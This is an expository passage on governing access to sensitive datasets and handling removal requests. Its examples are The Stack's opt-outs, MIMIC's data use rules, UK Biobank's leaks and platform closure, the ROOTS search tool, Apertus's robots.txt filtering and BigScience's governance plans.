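To download version 1 of The Stack, a user logs in to Hugging Face and clicks a button to accept the terms. The maintainers can then see the user's email address and username. The terms require users to follow the original licence of each piece of code and to replace their copy whenever the maintainers name a newer usable version. The maintainers promise to email users when that happens.

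The duty to update exists because developers can ask BigCode to remove their code. If Dana Whitlock has her settings file removed, everyone who downloaded the dataset is supposed to switch to a version without it. The maintainers can tell users to switch but cannot see whether they have. They also know little about who the users are, since an email address can be a throwaway. The version without near-duplicates had 20,100 downloads in one month, far too many to follow up by hand.

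Anyone who hosts or shares The Stack must include its terms of use and require new users to agree to them. The duty to update therefore still applies when someone copies the whole dataset. The clause less clearly covers a dataset such as Dolma, which includes only part of The Stack.

Version 3 has looser access controls, at least for the raw corpus. In July 2026 its Hugging Face card showed no terms to accept and no request for contact details, and one of the card's code samples read the files without an access token. The corpus has an open licence that requires attribution, and the card includes instructions for developers who want to request removal. Hugging Face can delete a file from its own copy, but no agreement obliges earlier downloaders to do the same, and it probably has no complete list of them to notify. The raw corpus is about 18 times the size of version 1, and nobody has redacted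 it, so the case for requiring at least a login is stronger than it was in 2022.

### Approving requests by hand

BigCode set stricter conditions for access to the 12,000 labeled snippets it used to train StarPII, its detector of personal information. Applicants fill in a form, and BigCode ignores incomplete forms. Users must agree to use the snippets only for training or testing models that remove personal information, and never to share them, even in modified form.

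The snippets came from The Stack, so anyone who had accepted that dataset's terms could already obtain the same code. The gate mainly protects the labels. Each label gives an item's type, position and value, so anyone with the dataset could extract the passwords and keys without running a detector.

The terms also rule out some useful privacy research. A researcher could not use the snippets to test whether a code model has memorised the passwords in them, because the terms allow only work on removing such data. No one could publish a version with the faulty account ID labels corrected, either. BigCode could grant exceptions, but the published terms do not mention any.

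The publisher also learns only what the applicant chooses to write on the form. Someone who wants the passwords can claim to be building a detector, and BigCode cannot see what happens to the file afterwards.

### Signing an agreement for hospital notes

MIMIC, the collection of intensive care records that includes the notes Landes and colleagues used, has a stricter process. Its makers removed direct identifiers but still treat the records as sensitive. They distribute the records through PhysioNet, a repository of medical research data. MIMIC's instructions require a researcher to complete a course on research with human subjects, become a credentialed PhysioNet user, and sign a data use agreement. The researcher can then download the records or work with them in the cloud, which MIMIC's makers recommend.

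Students can apply to PhysioNet too. MIT (2025) told those in a course on machine learning for healthcare to name their professor as a reference, with a phone number or email address, and to describe their research area in at least 20 words. PhysioNet can contact the professor and check the course record, so it can find out far more about these students than Hugging Face knows about The Stack's users.

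PhysioNet's licence forbids users from sharing access with anyone and limits them to lawful scientific research. Users must also keep the data secure and promptly report any passage that might identify a patient or an institution. These reports help correct the dataset, since users will come across identifying passages that its makers missed.

The restrictions also cover whatever researchers build from the data. PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) advise treating every derived dataset or model as sensitive and sharing it only on PhysioNet, under the same agreement. A team that trains a model on the notes should therefore not post it publicly on Hugging Face. This is a real loss of openness, but a freely released model could reveal memorised passages to people who haven't signed the agreement.

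The hardest rule to apply concerns outside AI services. A researcher who pastes a patient's notes into a chatbot sends them to the company that runs it. PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) ruled out ChatGPT and direct connections to OpenAI's models. It suggested Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, as long as researchers opted out of letting Microsoft staff review the data.

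The later guidance, PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), strongly recommends that researchers run models on their own machines. Researchers who use a cloud service must first verify that the provider does not keep the data, train models on it or let employees read it. PhysioNet warns that even a service advertising "zero data retention" may log or temporarily store records.

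Both notices say that the agreement bans sending records to third parties, then describe services that researchers may use. PhysioNet seems to treat a service that retains nothing as an extension of the researcher's own computer. But it admits that it cannot verify what the companies running these services do, and most researchers can only read a company's policy and settings. The rule therefore depends on promises from companies that have no contract with PhysioNet or the patients.

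The rule also limits which experiments researchers can run. They can run an open-weight model locally, but many of the strongest models run only on their developers' servers. Testing whether such a model could re-identify patients would be especially awkward, because an agent with web search might send details from the notes to a search engine.

### When approved users leak the data

UK Biobank is a health study that holds genetic, medical and lifestyle information about half a million British volunteers. It has tried offering the same data both as downloads and in a secure environment. From 2012, approved researchers could download records with direct identifiers removed. Their institutions signed an agreement to keep the records secure, not to share them, and to delete them when the project ended, normally after three years.

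UK Biobank (2026) published an oversight committee's review of how this worked. Over 12 years, tens of thousands of researchers on several thousand projects downloaded data. By 2026, about 700 institutions whose agreements had expired had not confirmed deleting the data. Some may have deleted it without filing the paperwork, but UK Biobank cannot tell which. The agreement allows audits, and the committee recommended carrying them out, starting with the riskiest cases.

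Other leaks happened by accident. Scientific journals often ask researchers to publish their analysis code, and some researchers uploaded participants' records to GitHub along with it. *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, an editorial by Rocher and Morley in the medical journal *BMJ*, cites a *Guardian* investigation which found that UK Biobank had issued at least 80 legal takedown notices. One file held millions of hospital diagnoses and appointment dates for more than 400,000 participants.

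Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* quotes UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, as saying that there had been no "hack or data breach". This is correct in the narrow sense that nobody broke in. UK Biobank also stresses that the records contain no names or addresses, and that it knows of no participant who has been identified without their cooperation.

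Rocher and Morley answer that indirect identifiers remain, and point out that the *Guardian* picked out one participant's record using two easily known facts. The test shows that a colleague or relative who knew two such facts could find the rest of a person's record in a leaked file. Because the participant cooperated, it does not show that a stranger has identified anyone.

UK Biobank first detected participant data on a code-sharing site in 2022. It has since introduced compulsory security training, automated searches of such sites and a tool that checks code for participants' data. UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* made that tool compulsory from April 30, 2026, for anyone posting new code on GitHub, and required researchers to register their public accounts. These measures address carelessness better than another promise would, because the people who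 uploaded the data had already promised not to share it.

### Working inside a secure environment

In a secure environment, researchers log in to the publisher's system, analyse the data there and take away only their results. UK Biobank built such a platform because its genome sequences were too large to download, and opened it to all approved researchers in 2021. It continued to offer ordinary downloads alongside the platform for three years.

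| Period | What approved researchers could take away |
|---|---|
| 2012 to 2021 | Participants' records |
| 2021 to mid-2024 | Participants' records, except whole genome sequences |
| Mid-2024 to April 2026 | Results only, with about 200 institutions exempt |
| First stage of reopening | Nothing |
| Later stages | Results that pass a check |

Under the system introduced in 2024, UK Biobank marked its own files so that nobody could download them, but researchers could still download files they had created, since they needed charts and tables for their papers. Nothing checked what those files contained, so a user could copy the participants' records into a new file, change them slightly and download them as results.

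In April 2026 an anonymous email alerted UK Biobank that participants' data was for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. Its staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned the study. Most offered either statistics that were already public or help with analysis, but three appeared to offer participants' records, and one of these described data on all 500,000 people. UK Biobank's own monitoring had not detected any of them.

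In two of the three cases, the hospital running the approved project said that someone not registered on the project had exported the data through a registered researcher's account. The third case remains unexplained. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data, but its account relies heavily on what the institutions told it.

The background checks may have worked as designed in those two cases, because they covered the account holder and not whoever was using the account. UK Biobank already required a second login step, which stops a stranger with a stolen password but not someone whose colleague passes on the code.

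UK Biobank closed the platform on April 23 and notified 28,582 researchers. It will now add an airlock: when a researcher asks to export a file, a person or program will check it for data about individual participants before releasing it. Checking by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so UK Biobank has ordered an automated system for 2027.

An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a British organisation that collects scientists' comments for journalists, calls the end of participant-level downloads the most important change, because the old arrangement depended on trust. That seems right once the airlock exists, but without it the platform also depended on trust, because researchers could decide for themselves what counted as a result.

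Official frameworks may not reveal such a gap. The UK Department of Health and Social Care published *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) in July. According to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026), the guidance focuses on the "Five Safes": safe data, projects, people, settings and outputs. UK Biobank had already adopted that framework. It reviewed researchers' publications to keep outputs safe, but the stolen records left in files that were never submitted to a journal.

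An airlock would be harder to run for interviews or chat logs. A program can recognise a table with one row per participant, but researchers who study interviews need to quote them, and a single quotation can identify the speaker. The checker would have to judge each passage, as a publisher does when rewriting a transcript.

Trained models are even harder to check. UK Biobank's committee worries that they may memorise training data, and nobody can detect this by reading a model's parameters. A secure environment for AI research therefore has to keep the models inside, test them for leaks before release, or require differentially private training and accept weaker models.

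### How long the closure lasted

UK Biobank first told researchers that it expected the platform to reopen in early May. Collins (2026) then announced in *UKB-RAP* that it would return in phases from September, at first without downloads of results. According to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, access depends on outside security experts, the government bodies that supply health records, and each institution's paperwork. An institution that has not confirmed its deletions must do so before its researchers can return.

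In November, Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that an independent security company had approved the platform but that UK Biobank was still waiting for official permission. The University of Manchester's notice for a December 16 event, *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), refers to a staged reopening, so some researchers may now be regaining access.

Researchers had lost access for more than six months because of a few people's actions. Some warned UK Biobank that they would miss thesis deadlines and funding milestones. Collins extended all projects by six months, which helps a long study more than a student about to graduate. New applicants also lost their place and have to apply again, according to UK Biobank's *My application was under review when the UKB-RAP closed* (2026).

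Researchers who hold their own copies of the data can keep working through a closure like this, an advantage of open data that has little to do with transparency. Specialised research also depends on which tools the platform supports. Researchers who study medical images objected to the 2024 change because the platform lacked the tools they needed, and UK Biobank created its exemptions in response.

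### Searching without downloading

BigScience opened the full ROOTS dataset to members of the BigScience Data organisation on Hugging Face, which interested researchers could apply to join (Piktus, Akiki and colleagues, 2023, *The ROOTS Search Tool*). Everyone else could search the same text through a public web page.

The tool returns passages of up to 128 words. It can look for an exact phrase or rank passages by how well they match the words in a query. Before showing a result, it masks the personal information it detects, so a reader can see that an email address was there but not what it was. The masking matters because BigScience redacted the web-crawl text before training BLOOM but left the original in the stored dataset.

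Copying the whole dataset through the search page would be impractical. Piktus and colleagues divided the dataset into about 2.2 billion passages for ranked searches, so collecting one passage a second would take 69 years. Someone who wanted a single document could still search for the last words of one passage to find the next.

Some audits require only a search tool. Piktus and colleagues used one to find at least 47 sources in BLOOM's training data for Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech, which the model could recite, and at least seven for a line from *Macbeth* that it could not. The tool also helped researchers discover test contamination involving XNLI, a standard language test.

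Other research requires the files themselves. Researchers cannot use a search tool to train a model or to run a new detector over every document. An auditor also cannot use it to measure how many identifiers the publisher's redaction missed, because the tool masks results before the auditor sees them.

The tool also helps the people in the dataset. Dana Whitlock could search for her name and flag a passage that invades her privacy, without joining a research organisation. But a stranger could also search for her name, and the mask does not hide the surrounding text. If the stranger already knows her email address, an exact search would show whether it appears in ROOTS and what was written around it. Limiting searches per user would slow down anyone looking up thousands of people, but it would not stop someone from looking up one person.

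Flagging a passage did not guarantee its removal. Piktus and colleagues collected the flags mainly for research on data governance, and BigScience's arrangements for handling removal requests lasted only as long as the project.

### What a gate achieves after a leak

Critics object that access controls fail once an approved user posts the file somewhere without them. This objection is nearly decisive for working passwords, since an attacker needs to read each one only once. It is weaker for health records or interviews, because a copy on an obscure marketplace reaches fewer readers than a page anyone can find and search, and the publisher may be able to get it taken down. Alibaba removed the UK Biobank listings from its marketplace Xianyu and now searches for new ones automatically.

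Controlling access also creates a record of who received the data, which can help trace a leak. UK Biobank's analysts linked a seller's screenshots to an approved project by comparing them with the data that project had received. They traced another listing through participant codes visible in a screenshot. UK Biobank then banned the institutions involved. The method is imperfect, because in one case the screenshot pointed to one project and the dataset itself to another.

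A publisher of interviews could make leaks traceable by giving each approved team a copy with different surrogates. If Dana became Ruth Calder in one copy and Helen Marsh in another, the name in a leaked transcript would show which team had received that copy. Two teams could find the differences by comparing their copies, but most leaks from UK Biobank's researchers seem to have been careless, and careless people don't usually try to hide where a file came from. Teams would also need a shared reference version to reproduce each other's results exactly.

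The most dependable benefit of controlling access is being able to notify the people who have copies. When AOL withdrew its search logs in 2006, it had no list of who had downloaded them. The maintainers of The Stack can at least email everyone who accepted the terms, and UK Biobank can refuse future access to an institution that ignores its messages. Even a promise with little legal force helps, because well-meaning users then know what to do when a file has to be deleted.

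It is much harder to judge how much gates deter people. None of these publishers seems to report how many applicants it refuses or how many people abandon the form. Leaked files and missing deletion reports are visible failures, but nobody can count the leaks that an agreement prevented.

### Who cannot get through

Stricter access rules also exclude people who might use the data well. UK Biobank accepts only researchers affiliated with a recognised organisation that has a record of health research. The organisation's country must comply with international regulations and not be under UK, US or EU sanctions. A retired epidemiologist or an independent programmer would have trouble meeting these conditions, however careful they were. For MIMIC, the main obstacle is finding a suitable reference, which is harder for someone who taught themselves machine learning than for an MIT student.

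Institutional affiliation did not prevent the leaks at UK Biobank, where the people responsible worked at or with approved institutions. An affiliation is useful mainly because it gives the publisher somebody to hold responsible. A publisher could get some of the same benefit from an independent researcher by checking their identity, requiring the same training and letting them work only in a secure environment, where they cannot take a copy of the data away.

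Access controls can also exclude critics. Tianshi Li was able to warn Anthropic about its interviews the day after it published them because anyone could download the files. With manual approval, Li might have waited weeks for access, and a publisher could reject a project likely to embarrass it. Terms that ban all re-identification would also block this kind of test unless they exempted research that reports problems to the publisher.

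The best arrangement depends on the dataset's size as well as its sensitivity. The Anthropic interviews would fit easily on a single computer in a secure environment, with a rewritten version open to everyone. The raw corpus of The Stack v3 is too large and too widely useful for anyone to check every export by hand. Requiring a login would take its users about a minute and let Hugging Face tell them about removed files, but it would still be unsafe to leave working keys in the files.

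## Removing people's data after release

Requiring users to log in lets a publisher tell them to delete a file, but someone first has to request its removal. BigCode calls such a request an opt-out. By the time a person opts out, the dataset already includes their material and strangers may have copied it.

### One request, step by step

The Stack came out on October 27, 2022. BigCode's *Milestones* dates both the opt-out process and a lookup page called "Am I in The Stack?" to November 15, nearly three weeks later. Suppose Dana Whitlock hears about the dataset on November 20 and wants her clinic's settings file removed.

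Dana types her GitHub username into the lookup page, which lists her repositories in the dataset. She chooses some or all of them to remove, and can add her commits (recorded changes to code) and her issues (posts in a project's discussion threads). A link then drafts her request as an issue in BigCode's GitHub repository for opt-outs. BigCode's *Datasets* explains that the maintainers use the issue to verify that she owns the repositories, which is easiest if she files it from the account that holds them.

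The request is public, so it also tells strangers which repositories somebody wants removed. Dana should change the clinic's password before she files it.

Dana then waits for the next version, which BigCode planned to release every three months. Version 1.1 appeared on December 1, 2022, but covered only requests submitted by November 15, the day the process launched. Her request would have taken effect in version 1.2, which had a cut-off of February 9, 2023. If she had filed it a day after that cut-off, no later release of version 1 would have removed her data, because the changelog ends at 1.2. The Stack v2 followed in 2024.

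BigCode planned to stop distributing the dataset in its current form and restrict its use, including for training new language models, if it could no longer maintain the dataset. However, version 1 is still available under its original terms.

The last step in removing someone's data depends on everyone who already has a copy of the dataset. People had downloaded The Stack 50,200 times by May 3, 2023, according to The Turing Way. The terms of version 1 require downloaders to switch to the newest usable version, but nobody checks whether they do.

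The maintainers may not always have switched to new versions promptly either. In *Legal issue(s)*, a developer, arborelia, complained that the lookup page showed their code as removed from version 2.1 while Hugging Face was still distributing version 2.0.1. They added that BigCode had trained StarCoder2 on 2.0.1, despite its own rule about updating.

Publishers have a good reason to keep old versions of a dataset, since nobody can repeat the StarCoder2 training exactly without the files BigCode used. But any old version left online still contains the files removed since. A publisher could move superseded versions to a secure environment where researchers could still check published results. It would have to keep casual users out, since they could otherwise compare two versions and see which files had been removed.

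For version 3, Hugging Face promises to apply opt-outs before each patch release. Even a prompt release might not remove Dana's file, because programmers copy each other's code. When several repositories contain nearly the same file, the training set includes only the copy from the repository with the most stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. If a popular project had copied Dana's settings file, the dataset might contain that project's copy, and a request covering only her own repositories would not remove it.

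### What the number of requests can show

When BigCode processed the data for StarCoder, 44 people had opted out. Two later counts, both undated, are much higher. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / bigcode-project issue stats* lists 1,664 issues in the opt-out repository, and a commenter in the Hugging Face discussion thread *Opt-out form* counted more than 1,700 requests. These are counts of requests rather than people. One person can file several requests, and one request from an organisation can cover the work of hundreds of people.

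The commenter added that the earliest requests seemed to have had no effect, because the code was still there. BigCode may have ignored them, or it may have been waiting for the next version.

By any of these counts, very few people have opted out. The training set of version 3 covers 173 million repositories, or about 100,000 for each request. This does not necessarily mean that nearly all developers are content to have their code in the dataset.

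A small number of opt-outs does not show that few people object, because people are counted only if they hear of the dataset, find their code in it, object, and finish the process. Suppose a dataset includes code by 10 million people, 1,700 of whom opted out. If all 10 million knew about it and everyone who objected filed a request, only 0.017% objected. But if just 20,000 knew, and half of the objectors gave up before filing, then 3,400 of those 20,000 objected, or 17%.

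The figure of 44 is particularly weak evidence of consent because version 1.2 included only the requests that arrived in about the first 12 weeks.

BigCode could give a clearer picture of how many developers object by publishing how many people found their code through the lookup page and what share of them then asked for its removal. That share would still overstate objections among developers in general, since worried people are more likely to look themselves up. A survey of randomly chosen developers in the dataset would be more accurate.

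When few people request removal, honouring their requests takes very little data out of the dataset. If each of 1,700 requests removed ten repositories, version 3 would lose about 0.01% of its training repositories. A publisher therefore can't plausibly argue that it needs to delay removals to keep the dataset useful.

### People the process misses

The lookup page searches for GitHub usernames. If Dana's settings file names the clinic's receptionist, who has never used GitHub, the receptionist has no username to enter. BigCode accepts emails from anyone concerned about personal information they have found in The Stack, but the receptionist would first have to learn that the file exists. Dana could also have trouble if she had lost access to an old account, because she would need another way to prove that the code was hers.

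Contributors to shared projects face a different obstacle. NixOS, for example, is an operating system that volunteers build together on GitHub. In the 2026 NixOS Discourse thread *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a contributor objected to having their work in the dataset but could not remove it, because the repositories belong to the NixOS organisation. They asked somebody with enough authority to file an opt-out request for all the repositories.

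Another member asked why anyone who felt this way would contribute under the MIT licence, which permits use "without restriction". The contributor answered that the licence also requires copies to keep the copyright notice, and that the dataset separates files from their notices. A third member pointed out that version 3 includes a licence-detection step, which helps users identify the licence. This does not fully answer the objection, because StarPII may have replaced the copyright holder's name in the training set with a placeholder.

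Some members thought removal was pointless because AI companies had already trained on the code. The contributor replied that removal had no downside and might keep the repositories out of future models. One member wanted their own contributions used so that models would get better at Nix, the language NixOS users write their configurations in.

BigCode's process removes whole repositories, so it cannot satisfy both people when two contributors disagree about removal. A contributor can list their own commits in a request, but version 3 of the dataset holds only one snapshot of each repository, without the commit history that would show who wrote each line. Even if Hugging Face could identify one person's lines, deleting them would leave broken files.

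A member therefore put the question on the agenda of the NixOS Steering Committee, which has seven members and needs four votes to act. In luj.fr's *Steering Committee Report* (2026), one committee member complains that even ordinary decisions can take days or weeks. It is unclear whether the committee has decided about The Stack. Whichever way it votes, some contributors will oppose how their work is treated.

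Most people will never face any of these obstacles, because they have not heard of the dataset.

### Whether to ask first

An opt-in dataset would include only material whose owners had agreed beforehand, so it would leave out people who had never heard of it. In the Hugging Face thread, a developer called this the right approach, writing "I never gave permission for this". The developer also suggested a standard file, like a website's robots.txt, in which repository owners could state their preference.

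A defender of The Stack replied that it was a practical middle ground, large enough to train good models and more open and consensual than the usual practice of scraping GitHub in secret. The developer called this a false dichotomy, which is fair, because a publisher can reject secret scraping and still ask permission. The defender also said that an opt-in dataset would be great to create.

Supporters of The Stack sometimes treat an open-source licence as sufficient permission. That argument has some force for copyright, since authors chose licences that let strangers reuse their work. But one commenter pointed out that Apache 2.0, a popular licence, is about 20 years old, so its early users could not have been thinking of language models. The argument does not work for files without a licence. Hugging Face kept these files in version 3, and *Fresh Data for Coding Models* notes that the public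 has no right to reuse them.

Version 3 is large enough to weaken the main objection to opt-in, which is that the dataset would be too small. Its training set has about 4.9 trillion tokens, compared with about 200 billion in version 1. If the owners of 4% of the version 3 data agreed, the result would be about as large as the version 1 training set, which was enough to train StarCoder.

But getting even 4% could be hard, and the people who agreed would not be typical. They would mostly be active programmers who follow news about AI. Owners of abandoned projects would not answer, so old code would largely disappear from the dataset, and a programming language with a few hundred users might disappear altogether. Careful people might also be more willing to share, which would mislead researchers measuring how often programmers leak passwords.

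Opt-in works better when people create something for the dataset. Volunteers record sentences for Mozilla's Common Voice, for example, and WildChat's users agreed to publication. Asking first respects authors better than an opt-out does, but the publisher still has to protect the other people those authors mention.

### Why copies defeat removal

LMSYS-Chat-1M is a public collection of a million conversations with chatbots. In one of them, somebody pasted code containing a Brazilian lending company's working key for AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Ayrey, who described the case as part of Truffle Security's scan of Hugging Face, found that other people had mirrored the key about 18 times.

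If the company had asked, the publisher of LMSYS-Chat-1M could have deleted the conversation from the original dataset. The company would then have had to find the copies and persuade each maintainer to delete it too. If 18 maintainers each had an independent 90% chance of complying, the chance that all of them would comply is only about 15%. Even if they all did, private downloads would still contain the conversation.

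Revoking the key avoids all of this. The company tells Amazon to stop accepting it, and every copy becomes harmless at once, including copies nobody knows about. This works just as well for the key that Ayrey found in 1,131 datasets.

The person who learns about the leak often can't revoke the key, though. Hugging Face scans new uploads to public repositories and emails the uploader when it finds a working secret. But every AWS key that Truffle Security could trace belonged to someone other than the dataset's publisher. The publisher can delete the key from the dataset, but the owner, who could revoke it, may not be told. Alerting the company that issued the key is more useful, because it can revoke the key or contact the owner.

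People whose data has been released can change a password, cancel a credit card and, with more trouble, move to a new email address, though the old address will still connect them to whatever they wrote under it. They can't revoke a name, a date of birth or a relative's medical history, so the only complete protection for this kind of information is to remove it before release.

Removing someone's data after release still helps a little. It keeps the information from new users of the official version and may stop the next dataset builder from copying it. The benefit is greatest in the first days, before many people have downloaded the files, which is a good reason to have the lookup page and request form ready on the day of release.

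### Models that have already learned from the data

When a publisher deletes a person's file from a dataset, models already trained on that file do not change. Training spreads the file's influence across a model's parameters, so no single parameter holds, for example, the person's email address.

The most reliable way to remove a person's data from a trained model is to retrain the model without that person's data. Retraining a large model can take thousands of chips, so a developer would normally collect many removal requests and apply them together. Researchers are developing methods, known as machine unlearning, that adjust the existing model and require less computation, but these may leave traces of the data.

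Even completely retraining a model without one person's data can expose someone else's. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, using GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They inserted email addresses from the Enron archive into Wikipedia text, each only once, and trained the model further on the result. They then prompted it with 25,000 short pieces of text from web pages and recorded every address it produced that was in the training text.

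The researchers then deleted those addresses from the text, trained the original GPT-2-XL again on the edited version, and repeated the prompts. The retrained model no longer produced the deleted addresses, but it produced others that the first model had not. They deleted these too and repeated the process. After four rounds, the same prompts produced no more addresses.

Retraining on identical data can also change which addresses a model produces, because the calculations vary slightly from run to run. To allow for this, the researchers trained five more models on the unchanged text. In every comparison, the models trained after a removal revealed more new addresses than these five did. The same happened when the researchers deleted a random tenth of the addresses, as might happen if ordinary users opted out.

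The newly exposed addresses seem to have been close to memorised from the start, since the original model already assigned them higher probabilities than the addresses that never appeared. The model always generated the most likely next token, which helps explain why they stayed hidden. If Dana's address was the most likely way to continue a prompt, a colleague's address that was second most likely would not appear. Once Dana's address was removed, the colleague's could appear instead.

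Training on fewer addresses usually reduces total leakage, even though a particular removal can shift the risk to someone else. In a separate experiment, Borkar and colleagues kept adding addresses to the training text and had the models generate text by choosing each token at random from the 40 most likely. In 41 of 45 comparisons, a model trained on more addresses revealed more of the addresses that were already in the data. Those in the first tenth of the data were more than seven times as likely to be revealed once the other nine tenths were added.

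These experiments covered only email addresses, and only models given brief extra training. The effect could be weaker or stronger in a large model trained from scratch on trillions of tokens. If it does carry over, a developer should not treat each removal request as a separate repair. Redacting every email address it can find would leave few others to take Dana's place. The developer should also test the whole model again after each retraining.

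Further training can also make a model reveal addresses that earlier tests failed to extract. Borkar and colleagues identified 177 addresses that a model had seen much earlier and started to produce after further training on similar names. When they removed the overlapping text from the later training data, all but ten stayed hidden. Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, so the original developer cannot promise that an address it failed to extract will never appear.

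### Apertus and opt-outs for old web pages

Apertus is a family of open language models built by two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the country's national supercomputing centre. Its developers tried to respect objections without waiting for individual requests, by applying recent opt-outs to old copies of web pages (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*).

Dataset builders who respect a site's robots.txt file usually check it only when they collect a page. If a forum blocked AI crawlers in 2024, pages collected from it in 2015 would stay in older datasets. The Apertus team ranked websites by how much text they contributed, took the top million in English and the top million in other languages, and downloaded their robots.txt files in January 2025. If a site's file blocked any of the AI crawlers on the team's list, the team removed the blocked content from every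 crawl between 2013 and 2024.

This removed about 8% of their English tokens and 4% of the rest. These losses are far larger than those from The Stack's opt-outs, partly because a site owner can refuse many AI crawlers with a few lines of text, while a programmer has to file a request for one dataset. Some site owners are also businesses with a commercial reason to refuse, so the difference does not measure how people feel about privacy.

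The method has gaps too. Whoever runs a website decides whether its pages are removed, so Dana could not remove her forum posts if the forum's owner allowed crawlers. The team also kept the pages of any site whose robots.txt file was unavailable. If the clinic had closed and taken down its website, it could no longer object through robots.txt, and its old staff page would stay in the data.

The list of refusals is also becoming outdated. Apertus 1.5 was released in July 2026 with data up to April of that year, but its developers reused the January 2025 list, according to the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026). A site that first blocked AI crawlers in March 2025 could therefore have its older pages in the training data. Keeping one list makes the two versions easier to compare and reproduce, but developers could get the same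 benefit by dating each list and releasing a new one with each model.

Apertus's filter removes pages from its developers' training data but not from the public datasets they started with, so anyone can still download the excluded pages. But the team publishes its filtering code, so other developers can apply the same opt-outs without anyone having to release another copy of the web data.

To reduce memorisation, the team also skips about one token in 50 when it trains the model to predict text. This interrupts long passages, and in tests it suppressed word-for-word copying even of texts that the model had seen 128 times. Skipping tokens protects short identifiers much less. If an email address is eight tokens long and the skipped tokens fall at random, there is about an 85% chance that training skips none of them.

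The developers planned to handle deletion requests made after training by filtering the model's output. Under the policy quoted in *Apertus*, an Open Source Initiative forum thread, they will regularly publish a file of hashes that reflects the deletion requests they have received, and they advise users to download and apply it every six months. A user's software could then hash each name the model writes and block any whose hash is in the file.

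Publishing hashes instead of names avoids releasing a readable list of everyone who asked to be forgotten. It may not hide them completely. Unless the design prevents it, a stranger who suspects that Dana Whitlock is on the list could hash her name and look for a match. The filter could also block harmless sentences about another Dana Whitlock, and miss sentences about the right one if the model misspelled her name.

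The first version's model card, Hugging Face's *Apertus 70B 2509*, still said "Currently no output filter is provided" and asked users to check back. Even a finished filter would depend on the people running the model to install it and keep it up to date. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) mentions that Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, runs Apertus locally. Bajour would have to maintain the filter itself, as would every other organisation with its own copy. Somebody looking for private information would leave it off. The filter would be much more dependable in a chatbot service, where the company running the model can apply it to every answer.

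## Who decides what is released and to whom

A dataset's governing body is the group with authority to decide whether the publisher honours a removal request, redacts passwords or lets an outsider read the original files. It sets the dataset's purpose, weighs requests for access, approves changes and hears complaints. It can also stop a release, as UK Biobank did when it closed its platform.

Most published datasets have no such body. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) describes two common arrangements. On a public site such as Hugging Face, the uploader alone judges whether they have the right to share a dataset, often without the legal knowledge to tell. In a central archive, the organisation that runs it makes all the decisions, and the people in the data generally cannot see or challenge them.

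### BigScience's plan for local hosts

Jernite and colleagues designed an alternative for BigScience, the collaboration that built ROOTS. Their design has six roles, shown here using the invented example of a Kenyan newspaper's archive.

| Role | Task | Who it might be |
|---|---|---|
| Rights-holders | Decide whether to share their data | The paper's writers and the people they mention |
| Provider | Supplies the data and sets conditions | The newspaper |
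| Host | Stores the data and controls access | A university in Nairobi |
| Modeler | Requests data to train or study models | A laboratory in Berlin |
| Stewardship organisation | Brings the others together and supplies standard contracts and tools | A new international body |
| Helpers | Advise on local law and speak for affected groups | Kenyan lawyers and a digital-rights group |

The data would stay with hosts near the people it came from. *Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Pai and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons: a nearby host can better judge whether a project fits what the provider intended, and a host and provider in the same country work under the same law.

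Contracts would pass each condition down the chain. If the newspaper allowed only non-commercial research, the university would have to impose that limit on the laboratory and could add limits of its own. The laboratory could not share the files, and might have to replace its copy after a fixed period. These two rules are meant to make removal effective. If the university deleted an article at the request of someone named in it, the article would disappear from the laboratory's copy when that copy was next replaced, and nobody else should have a copy.

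The stewardship organisation would not be a party to any of these contracts. It could give standard terms to a small newspaper that has no lawyers, but only the university could enforce the laboratory's promises.

BigScience's draft contract shows how hard it is to write terms between data hosts and providers. One clause makes the provider's permission "irrevocable, perpetual", but another lets either side end the contract by giving reasons and 60 days' notice. Both must then stop using the data within 14 days and afterwards delete it, though they can keep anything already made from it, such as a trained model. The people named in the articles would not be parties to the contract, so they would depend on the host to honour their requests.

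### What BigScience built for ROOTS

BigScience never fully set up the international organisation. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper on the model trained on ROOTS, attributes this to the short time between the start of the project and training. BigScience did adopt parts of the plan. It asked some providers, including the French newspaper *Le Monde*, for permission, and kept the corpus's 498 component datasets separate for most of the processing so that it could treat each according to its circumstances.

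BigScience then made 223 of the 498 components directly available. It held back the other 275 after considering their licences, privacy risks and agreements with their original custodians, but researchers could apply to work with the full corpus. The 223 are 45% of the components, but their share of the text could be very different, since the web crawl alone makes up 38% of the text. BigScience also kept the files on Hugging Face instead of with hosts around the world.

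Participants in the BigScience project aimed for consensus, which meant answering the concerns of everyone who was directly affected or had relevant expertise before moving on (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, *BigScience*, 2022). More than 1,200 people registered, and 365 made contributions that the researchers could trace. Most survey respondents said they had joined as volunteers. A grant provided computing time on a French public supercomputer.

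Members of several working groups had to reach a consensus on which personal information to remove from the web text. They argued because the available tools would also delete harmless numbers and dates that the model needed to learn from. They eventually agreed on a set of search patterns.

BigScience also chose not to become a legal entity. This made it easier for individuals to join without formal approval from their employers, but left the project unable to pay contributors or buy licences for data. When trying to reach consensus threatened a deadline, Hugging Face often assigned its own resources to the problem. Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would have achieved as much without those resources.

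BigScience held its last organised event in May 2022. In June, Jernite, Pai and colleagues still described the data organisation as under construction. BigScience's governance ended with the workshop, but Piktus and colleagues hoped that a future project with the same hosts and agreements might act on the complaints their search tool collected.

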